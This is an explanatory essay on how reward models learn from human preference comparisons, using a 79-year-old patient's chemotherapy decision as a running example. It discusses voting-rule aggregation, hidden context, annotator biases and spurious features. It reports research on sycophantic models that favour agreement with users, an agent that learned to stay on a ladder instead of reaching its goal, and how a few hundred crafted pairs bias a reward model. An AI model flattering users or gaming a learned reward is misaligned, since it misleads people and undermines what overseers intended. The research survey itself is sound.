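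Suppose annotators compare three responses to the 79-year-old woman and make no mistakes. One response encourages her to have the third round of chemotherapy to prolong her life, another suggests stopping and focusing on comfort, and the last is a neutral list of considerations. 60% of the annotators rank prolonging life first, comfort second and the neutral reply last. The other 40% rank comfort first, the neutral reply second and prolonging life last.

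| Response | Wins against prolonging | Wins against comfort | Wins against neutral | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonging | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Comfort | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Prolonging beats each of the others by a clear majority, but comfort has the highest average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by this average, which is a rescaled version of the score used in an old voting rule called the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

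Fitting the formula to the table gives comfort a score of 1.55, prolonging 1.24 and the neutral reply 0. The fitted model predicts that annotators will choose comfort over prolonging 58% of the time, but only 40% do.

The outcome is defensible, since nobody ranks comfort last and 40% rank prolonging last, but its dependence on which replies are compared, and how often, is harder to defend. With the annotators' views unchanged, prolonging would have won by 60 to 40 if the developers had left out the neutral reply, which nobody ranks first. Prolonging would also get the highest score if more than half of the comparisons were between prolonging and comfort and the rest were split evenly between the other two pairs.

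The majority could also change the result by lying. If all of them claimed to rank the neutral reply above comfort, comfort's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and prolonging would come first with 0.6. Prolonging would still come first if only a little over a third of them lied. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive.

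### How much people care

Even the complete table of win rates doesn't show how strongly each group feels. Suppose the annotators could rate each response from 0 to 10. The majority might give prolonging 10, comfort 9 and the neutral reply 0, while the minority gives comfort 10, the neutral reply 9 and prolonging 0. Comfort would then have the highest average rating, 9.4 against 6 for prolonging. Or the majority might give prolonging 10, comfort 1 and the neutral reply 0, while the minority gives comfort 10, the neutral reply 9 and prolonging 8. Prolonging would then average 9.2 and comfort only 4.6. Both sets of ratings produce the same choices, so no method that receives only choices can tell which is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any learner given unlimited comparisons and nothing else will put the average utilities in the wrong order for some set of annotators.

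The paper's example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority can't afford college without it. Each comparison counts equally, however much the information matters to the user, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. The paper warns that optimizing for average utility instead can also be dangerous, because it gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences.

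Comparisons put average utilities in the right order if hidden context shifts each response's appeal by an independent random amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. This assumption may be roughly true of tiredness or passing moods, but it fits end-of-life decisions poorly, because advice to prolong treatment divides people much more than a neutral reply does.

### Learning a spread of scores

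The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version the model gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

loss = −log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where A is the chosen response and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some annotators love and others hate can then get a middling mean with a large σ. In the other version the model spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

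This second version can reproduce all three win rates in the chemotherapy table exactly. It does so if comfort always scores 2, the neutral reply always scores 1, and prolonging scores 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The spread in scores correctly identifies prolonging as the response that people disagree about. But 3 and 0 are arbitrary, and 300 and −50 would fit just as well, so the spread doesn't measure how much annotators care.

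The team tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels mark the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. With the normal version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the team mixed the two without telling the model which labels were which. The method could detect that context was missing but could not identify it.

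They also tried scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. The test prompts were written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and each came with one safe and one harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version with a fixed list of scores. On helpfulness comparisons, the cautious version was two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model.

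This kind of caution reflects a view about fairness. In the chemotherapy example, it would select comfort, because prolonging sometimes scores 0. That protects the 40% who rank prolonging last but denies the 60% who rank it first their top choice. The comparisons don't determine whether this is the right way to treat a disagreement.

### One word for several demands

Annotators who follow the same instruction may still apply different standards. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries, who described in 40 words on average how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

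Most people who asked for truthfulness used a word such as "factual" or "accurate" without explaining it. Those who explained it wanted different things. Some asked for claims with reliable sources, preferably expert consensus. Others wanted every side of a question so that they could make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed. People also commonly asked the model to admit when it didn't know.

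For a woman considering a third round of chemotherapy, a truthful answer could mean the average survival gain reported in trials, the case for and against continuing, or a blunt statement that the treatment probably won't help. An annotator told to prefer the more truthful response has to pick one of these meanings, and the label doesn't record which.

People disagreed more openly about other qualities. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what the model may say, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Of all respondents, 18% objected to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Response B, which tells the woman not to give up, would probably bother these respondents.

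These percentages are rough. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers. Their answers show what came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The answers are better evidence that people mean different things by "truthful" than of how common each meaning is.

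Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that binary comparisons can't capture conditions such as "not by default, but if requested". This seems too strong. The request is part of the prompt, so a reward model could learn the condition from enough pairs with and without the request. Conditions that refer to what the assistant does in other conversations are harder to learn.

### Priorities about the whole policy

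A person might want an assistant to treat patients with the same prognosis alike, and not to suggest stopping treatment more readily to a woman of 79 than to a man of 50. This standard requires the assistant's answers to the two patients to match, but it doesn't determine which response to the woman is better. An annotator who sees only her conversation therefore can't apply it.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study such priorities in a formal model where each person judges a decision rule by several standards at once. Their simplest example has two goods and two recipients, such as two doses of a scarce drug and two patients. An egalitarian wants each patient to get one dose, so they would give the first dose to patient A if B is getting the second, and to B if A is getting it. When the egalitarian is asked only about the first dose,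 these two possibilities cancel, and the egalitarian priority has no effect on the answer.

Suppose the same person also cares a little about family, and A is a relative. This slight preference then decides both answers. A learner that treats each case separately will model the person as caring only about family and give both doses to A. The more egalitarian the person is, the closer this rule comes to being the worst possible one by their own standard. A more sophisticated learner wouldn't help, because Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases any weight on the egalitarian priority, from zero up to almost all of the total, fits the answers equally well.

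The cancellation is exact only under the assumption that people give the same weight to every way the rest of the rule might behave. Real annotators may guess what an assistant usually does, and their answers would then carry some information about fairness across cases. But the learner doesn't have access to those guesses. Flanigan and Si also show that partial information can lead a learner to the wrong result. Someone who wants A to get slightly more than half of the goods over time may favour A in each separate case, and the learner then gives everything to A. They propose asking people for their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

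Forced choices also hide the difference between indifference and conflict. An annotator has no reason to prefer either of two responses that differ only in a comma, but may have strong reasons on both sides when one response respects the woman's decision and the other checks whether depression is driving it. A Bradley–Terry model can give both pairs a score difference near zero. Flanigan and Si keep the evidence for each option separate, so that indifference means little evidence for either option and conflict means a lot for both.

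People seem to feel conflicted when they make such choices. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews with 20 people who had talked through three kidney allocation decisions each. One had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live twenty more and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Eighteen of the 20 showed some sign of indecision, although the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any spoken answer. In simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report that they were undecided. The simulated people knew when they were undecided and reported it as the learner expected, so the benefit with real annotators could be smaller.

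### Wanting years, or wanting what they allow

A person who chooses a longer life may want the years themselves or something the years make possible, such as seeing a grandchild grow up. In an everyday example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

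They show that a standard way of learning rewards systematically gets this wrong. Suppose people judge each step by its immediate benefit plus everything good they expect to follow from it, but the learner assumes they consider only the immediate benefit. If the data compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations together, the learned reward equals the expected future benefit, up to a constant. The learner therefore treats a useful means as if it were pleasant in itself. With longer sequences, it learns a mixture of immediate and expected future benefit.

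Marklund and colleagues construct a case where a reward that favours useful steps is disastrous. An agent waits in an ordinary situation until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate one, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can go on to the goal, which gives a large reward once and returns it to the long wait. With a reward of 100 and an average wait of 100 steps, going round this loop earns about 0.97 points per step. If the learned reward wrongly assigns 5 points to the intermediate situation, staying there earns 5 learned points per step, against about 1 for going round the loop, so the agent stays. By the person's own standard, it then loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

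Chemotherapy resembles the intermediate situation. It is unpleasant, and people accept it for what may follow. They can often have more of it, while a granddaughter's wedding happens once. An assistant that learned to value treatment for its own sake would keep recommending it after the wedding, when the woman no longer had her reason for it.

The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real rewards to mix means and ends less neatly than their definition requires. However, a longer version of the paper (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives some evidence from an earlier experiment, in which an agent played *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from people. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A chatbot that manages a patient's care over several months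 might get stuck in a similar way, although one that answers a single question and stops can't.

Better-chosen comparisons could, in some cases, distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. For example, Alice could choose between vegetables and an equally healthy ice cream, and a survey could offer extra years of life in which the person would be unconscious. But the learner must still allow for the possibility that people are choosing with the future in mind, and it needs information about what future they expect. An annotator who picks continued treatment because she overestimates its chance of success gives the same label as one who knows the odds and wants the extra weeks anyway.

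### Values and mistakes

As the annotator who overestimates the treatment illustrates, a learner needs some idea of how well a person pursues their values to infer those values from their choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two parts: a reward, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all their skills and biases. The learner observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

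An annotator who always picks the response that encourages more treatment might want people to live longer and choose accordingly. She might instead want them to die sooner but reliably pick the response that is worse by her own standard, or she might have no view and pick encouraging responses out of habit. All three explanations predict the same label for every pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, even if the learner can predict the person perfectly.

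Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help identify the annotator's values. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The account in which the annotator has no values needs little more than a description of what she does, so it is about as short as any account can be. A realistic account has to list her values and biases separately and is probably longer. Reversing both her values and her planner adds almost nothing to the length, so the account in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as simple as the realistic one. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because program length depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages would favour the realistic account.

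Nobody seriously believes that the annotator wants people to die sooner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and explain it by people's shared assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they could not have derived from the behaviour itself. A learner needs such assumptions too. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people choose the better option apart from random error.

Absurd accounts of a choice are easy to rule out, but reasonable people disagree about others. An annotator may pick Response B because reading about death upsets her. One learner could treat this as a bias to correct, and another as a sincere wish for gentle answers. If the wording shouldn't matter in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, at least one of the two majority choices must be a mistake, but the choices don't show which.

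### Modelling how people decide

If learners go wrong because they assume the wrong planner, a more realistic one should help. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026) try this with kidney allocation in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Earlier interviews had found that people simplify the information before they compare patients. Some consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many, and some count the details that favour each patient and choose the patient with more.

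Their model therefore has two stages. The first learns an editing rule for each detail, which might leave a number unchanged, ignore it, turn it into yes or no, or shrink differences between large values. The rule for one detail can depend on another detail. The second stage uses a fixed rule, such as Bradley–Terry, to combine the edited details into a choice. Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from a few general conditions, such as that the order of the two options shouldn't matter. Another condition, in its simplest form, is that the effect of changing two details together should follow from the effects of changing each alone.

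The model predicted people's kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models, and its readable rules can correct errors of interpretation. If someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents, a model that adds a fixed amount for each dependent will wrongly predict that they favour a patient with three children over a patient with one. It will also treat each additional dependent as worth some number of years, although this person gives additional dependents no weight.

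The method recovers the rule a person uses, which may differ from the rule they would endorse. One person may ignore the number of dependents because they believe, after reflection, that every parent has an equal claim, while another may ignore it to save effort on the fortieth pair of the day. Both make the same choices and get the same editing rule, so the model can't distinguish them without the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Cousins and colleagues don't claim that it can, and they present their conditions as partly a description of how people choose and partly a view of how they should.

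The kidney model also has an advantage that chatbot models lack, because the researchers chose in advance a short list of details to describe each patient. No such list exists for responses to the woman considering chemotherapy. Someone has to decide to record whether a response leaves the decision to her before a model can learn whether annotators respond to that detail, simplify it or ignore it.

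## How surface features get into preference data

Reward models learn to score long or warm responses higher mainly because such responses win more often in the training data. Annotators may like length or warmth. But a surface feature can also be more common in winning responses because of who wrote the responses, how the developers worded the task, or a few hundred unusual pairs.

### What annotators can check quickly

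Raters can see in a moment that a response is fluent, but finding out whether it is true takes much longer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied how this affects ratings of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in the texts, and another rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the overall rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the request did.

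In a second experiment, the team told the models to write either cautiously or with authority, without showing annotators these instructions, and checked a sample of the texts for errors. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the team's count, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. Rated quality also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), although good texts may simply sound more assertive. The missed errors are better evidence that confidence misleads annotators, even if the team's own checks weren't perfect.

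Length is just as easy to see. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people often preferred the longer of two texts with the same content.

An annotator comparing the two replies to the woman who may decline chemotherapy immediately sees that Response B offers sympathy and five suggestions. The annotator needs medical knowledge to judge whether newer drugs are a realistic option after two rounds of treatment, and some thought to notice that B never asks what the woman wants the extra time for.

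### Which features predict the choice

Later work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, builds on an analysis by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 judge which response in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A feature φ counts as +1 if Response A has more of it, −1 if Response B does, and 0 if they are similar. The team then fitted

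P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where σ is the logistic function and each weight α measures how much a feature matters when the others are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score built from named features. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win. These effects add up when features occur together. Six points correspond to a weight of about 0.24, so a response with four features of that strength would win about 72% of the time.

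Annotators can also favour replies that agree with a user when that user is someone else. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of the misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. Since neither reply could flatter them, those who chose the false one had probably just been convinced by it.

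Testing a fixed list of 23 features cannot reveal any others. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to discover features in seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair of responses, they turned each response into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learned to describe each difference with about four out of 32 recurring features, and a language model named the features from examples. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

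Several of their results are relevant to the chemotherapy example. LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries.

| Feature | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) | Which reply has more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | LMArena | +19 | B |
| Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | Community Alignment | +17 | B |
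| Optimistic framing without criticism | Community Alignment | +12 | B |
| Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | HH-RLHF | +7 | B |
| Answer depends on the person's circumstances | Community Alignment | +1 | A |

An annotator with these habits could choose B without having any view about chemotherapy. But the figures are averages over many kinds of question and come from different groups of people, so they can't simply be added up. Habits also vary within a group. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists.

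The effect of hedging is harder to predict. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. PRISM's developers encouraged annotators to raise contentious topics, and in that dataset definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, but refusing to give any opinion lowered it by 14. A hedged reply to the woman could therefore win if annotators see her question as a moral controversy and lose if they see it as a request for advice.

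### Agreement that the user deserves

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), and judged whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set of 299 responses, the model's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time.

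Between 40% and 70% of pairs, depending on the dataset, contained two equally agreeable responses. In the rest, annotators chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena look quite different, however, when valid claims are separated from invalid ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable response won, minus the percentage in which it lost.

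| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong, which fits the usual account of sycophancy. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured it much more when the user was right or the question was open. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the general claim that annotators reward flattery. They also point out that annotators could have good reasons to prefer agreement in a dataset full of valid claims, and a model trained on that dataset could still learn to agree too readily.

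In the chemotherapy example, agreement works against the other surface features. The woman is leaning towards declining treatment, and Response A tells her that this is reasonable. If annotators choose A, a developer might conclude that they respect her right to decide, when they would have endorsed whatever she was leaning towards. To distinguish these explanations, the developer needs a different prompt, such as one where she wants the third round because she believes it will cure her, although her oncologist has said it can't. A reply to that prompt can respect her decision and still correct her about the odds, but one that merely agrees with her won't correct the mistake.

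### Two responses from two authors

A feature can predict the label even if annotators ignore it. The responses in a pair often come from different language models, and a model that gives better answers may also have a distinctive style.

Suppose a strong model's answers beat a weak model's 70% of the time on content alone. The strong model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 30%, and neither uses them more in its better answers. In 56% of pairs only the strong model uses a list (0.8 × 0.7), and in 6% only the weak one does (0.2 × 0.3). Among these pairs, the response with the list wins

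(0.56 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.3) / 0.62 = 66%

of the time, although the annotators don't care about lists. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but not necessarily where the model is used. If the strong model wrote both responses, the list would no longer predict anything.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 preference pairs from a collection that many open reward models train on. When only one response had a list-like structure, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These percentages can't show whether annotators like lists or whether better answers tend to have them.

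Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge "counterfactual pairs", in which a language model had rewritten a response to exaggerate one feature while trying to keep the rest the same. Across five features, including length, jargon and vagueness, more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average). People may therefore favor such features in ordinary data partly because they often appear alongside other qualities people like. But the rewrites are extreme. One of them turns "healthy blood pressure" into "hemodynamic homeostasis", and people who dislike that may still be impressed by a moderate amount of jargon.

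If Response B came from a model with better medical knowledge, annotators might rightly prefer that model's answers about drug doses and side effects. Those answers would also contain its bullet points and closing referrals, so a reward model could learn to favor these features, even in answers to the woman's question, where medical knowledge is not the main issue.

Using one model to write all the responses doesn't fully solve the problem. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to hold conversations about values, but PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment prompted a single model to write four answers with "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer, and Community Alignment's in topics and values. But in Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered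 a response's win rate by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the drop. When the team read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked.

The same problem could affect respect for a patient's autonomy. A model told to emphasise personal choice might insert a line about it into a reply on how to read a prescription label. Annotators would sensibly reject the reply as off-topic, and their labels would count against mentioning the patient's choice.

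### What the task asks annotators to do

HH-RLHF's crowdworkers are asked to imagine that they wrote the request, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why the datasets differ on agreement. This is plausible, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the role.

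The datasets differ most clearly on refusals. According to Movva and colleagues, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points on LMArena, often because voters chose an unsafe answer over a justified refusal. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. In one part of that dataset, annotators had to pick the more harmful of two responses, and the developers recorded the other one as preferred. Telling the woman that only her oncologist can guide her is a mild refusal. LMArena voters might dislike it, while annotators looking for the more harmful reply might pass over it because it seems safe, and it would then be recorded as preferred.

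Detailed instructions may reduce the influence of surface features. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the responses human voters chose on Chatbot Arena were 20% longer on average than those they rejected. With GPT-4 as the judge, the difference was 36% in AlpacaEval, which asks for a general preference, but 13% in UltraFeedback, which asks for separate scores for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues think the separate scores may explain the smaller difference, though again the responses differ between datasets.

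Asking human annotators to rate qualities separately doesn't guarantee that they will judge each one independently. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though they were told to judge facts without regard to the request. The team suspects that a bad first impression affected the other ratings. Similarly, an annotator who finds Response A cold may also mark it down for accuracy.

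Asking raters to imagine being the user can also favour comforting replies. A healthy thirty-year-old who tries to imagine being a 79-year-old woman exhausted by chemotherapy may choose the reply that tells her not to give up, because that is what he would like to hear.

### A few hundred pairs

A surface feature can influence a reward model even when it is rare in the data. Zhang and colleagues showed this using the UltraFeedback dataset. They kept the 71,600 pairs with a clear difference in quality and deleted every example that contained the format they wanted to study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs that were identical except for the format, always labelling the formatted response as better.

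A reward model was trained on each mixture and tested on 200 new pairs that again differed only in format. An unbiased model should score the formatted response higher about 50% of the time.

| Biased pairs added (share of data) | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

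A share of 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs, and about 100 pairs were enough to move the preference for lists by 20 points. The small preference for bold text that appeared without any biased pairs is barely larger than chance would explain in a test of this size, but it may also come from the language model the team started with.

The result is less surprising than the percentages make it seem, because the team had deleted all other examples of the format. The added pairs were less than 1% of the data but provided all of the evidence about bold text or lists. Nothing else distinguished the two responses in these pairs, so the model could fit the labels only by rewarding the format. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other pairs contain lists, and some of them would count against the bias. The experiment therefore shows how little data is needed to corrupt a reward model when the rest of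 the dataset contains no evidence about a feature, not that any 500 careless labels will do so.

A large general dataset probably contains few conversations about dying, with perhaps only a few hundred pairs about stopping treatment. If most of those pairs came from one batch, in which annotators followed guidelines to prefer replies that send patients back to their doctors, the reward model would have almost no examples of a good reply without a referral.

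### When the surface is part of the value

Developers can't simply list these features and correct for all of them, because others besides the referral to a doctor can belong to either the surface or the value. Gentleness is the clearest case. Patients in studies reviewed in *Compassion in healthcare* felt that compassion eased their suffering, and those who had gone without it described frustration and a loss of dignity and hope. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* found that patients who perceived more empathy did better on all four emotional outcomes it measured, whereas clinicians' ratings of their own empathy predicted none of them. These are associations, and patients who feel better may also see more empathy. Still, few people would deny that being gentle with a dying person is part of treating her well, so a reward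 model that ignored gentleness would have learned the value wrongly.

Patients may see a doctor as kinder for giving better news. *Communication of Bad News to Patients* describes a randomised trial from 2015 in which 100 patients watched videos of actors playing doctors talking to someone with advanced cancer. The doctors made the same number of empathetic statements and had the same posture, but one gave a more optimistic message. Patients rated that doctor as more compassionate (15 against 23, on a scale from 0 (best) to 50). An annotator who wants the kinder reply may therefore choose the more hopeful one, and the label will favour that reply's claim about the patient's prospects, whether or not it is true.

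The value of other features also depends on context. The most important part of Response A is its statement that the answer depends on what she wants, but the same statement would be evasive if she had asked how many months the treatment usually adds. Extra length helps if it describes what those months are like, but not if it repeats that she is strong.

Even within one conversation, a gentle tone doesn't show whether a reply is good. One gentle reply might tell the woman that a third round will probably give her a few more weeks, and another, equally gentle, might tell her that doctors can work wonders these days. Gentleness in the first reply helps her take in something she needs to know, while in the second it is a way to avoid telling her. Anyone who wants to correct the labels has to read both replies closely enough to notice this difference, which hurried annotators didn't do.

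## Why a reward model learns the surface feature

Better annotators would not be enough to solve this problem. Even if every annotator held the same value, applied it without mistakes and ignored length, a reward model trained on their choices could still learn to score long responses higher. This can happen only if the response that better reflects the value is also longer in most of the training pairs, as it may be for any of the reasons in the previous section, and the model measures length more precisely than it measures the value.

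Text easily meets the second condition. Length is a count, and a bullet point is a single character. But to tell whether a reply leaves the decision with the 79-year-old woman, a model has to work out what she asked, what the reply recommends and how much choice it leaves her, and the model will sometimes get this wrong.

### A worked example with two weights

Let v be the difference between two responses in how well they meet the value, scaled to have variance 1. Annotators choose the response that meets the value better. The reward model has only a noisy reading of v, x = v + noise, where the noise has variance s² and is unrelated to anything else. It also has f, the difference in a surface feature such as length, scaled to have variance 1. The correlation between f and v is p, but f has no effect of its own on annotators' choices.

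The model scores the pair with a weighted sum, ax + bf, and training picks the weights that predict v with the smallest average squared error. At those weights the remaining error can't be correlated with x or f, because a change in one of the weights would then reduce it further. This gives two equations:

a(1 + s²) + bp = 1

ap + b = p

Their solution is

a = (1 − p²) / (1 + s² − p²)

b = s²p / (1 + s² − p²)

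If the noise is as large as the value (s² = 1) and p is 0.8, the noisy reading gets a weight of 0.26 and the surface feature gets 0.59, although no annotator cared about that feature.

The model uses length to compensate for its poor estimate of the value. This makes sense if the only aim is to predict more labels of the same kind. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the estimate alone correctly predicts the annotators' choice in 75% of pairs, length alone in 80%, and the weighted sum of the two in 83%.

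The model errs most when the value and the surface feature favour different responses. Suppose Response A is one unit better for the woman, Response B is one unit longer, and the model's reading is exactly right. A's score minus B's is 0.265 − 0.588 = −0.323, so the model scores B higher. With noise in the reading, it scores B higher in 89% of such comparisons. Conflicts of any size make up about a fifth of all pairs in this example, and the model gets 37% of them right, compared with 95% of the rest.

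The number of training pairs appears nowhere in the formulas. More pairs of the same kind only bring the estimated weights closer to 0.26 and 0.59. What helps is a clearer reading or a weaker correlation:

| Noise (s²) | Correlation (p) | Weight on the reading | Weight on the surface feature | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 37% |
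| 1 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Statisticians know this problem from trying to control for a badly measured cause. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the temperature, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92% of the simulations. They also found that larger samples make such false findings more likely, because the misattributed effect becomes easier to detect.

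Developers train reward models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula rather than by minimizing squared errors. When the quantities are normally distributed, this difference multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the same response still scores higher. Random labelling mistakes also shrink both weights by the same factor.

A model can also learn the surface feature when there is no noise. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses a linear model that observes everything relevant without error. Suppose the value is 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the surface feature always equals z₁ + z₂ in the training data. Weights of 2, 2 and 0 on z₁, z₂ and the surface feature fit the data perfectly, but so do ⅔, ⅔ and 1⅓. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the second set because it has the smallest sum of squares of any perfect fit.

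### Simple features come first

In the linear example, the model is given a measurement of the value as an input. A neural network has to learn to measure the value while also learning how to use that measurement, which further biases it towards features that are easy to detect.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured this bias separately from the sensible kind of reliance in the linear example. They generated data with two correlated features, one a better guide to the label and the other easier to extract from the input. They compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier, which itself makes some use of the easy feature. Linear models stayed close to that classifier. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer relied on the easy feature more than the best classifier did, and the excess grew with depth. In one set-up,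 the networks relied too much on the easy feature even though it matched the label 85% of the time and the other feature matched it 90% of the time.

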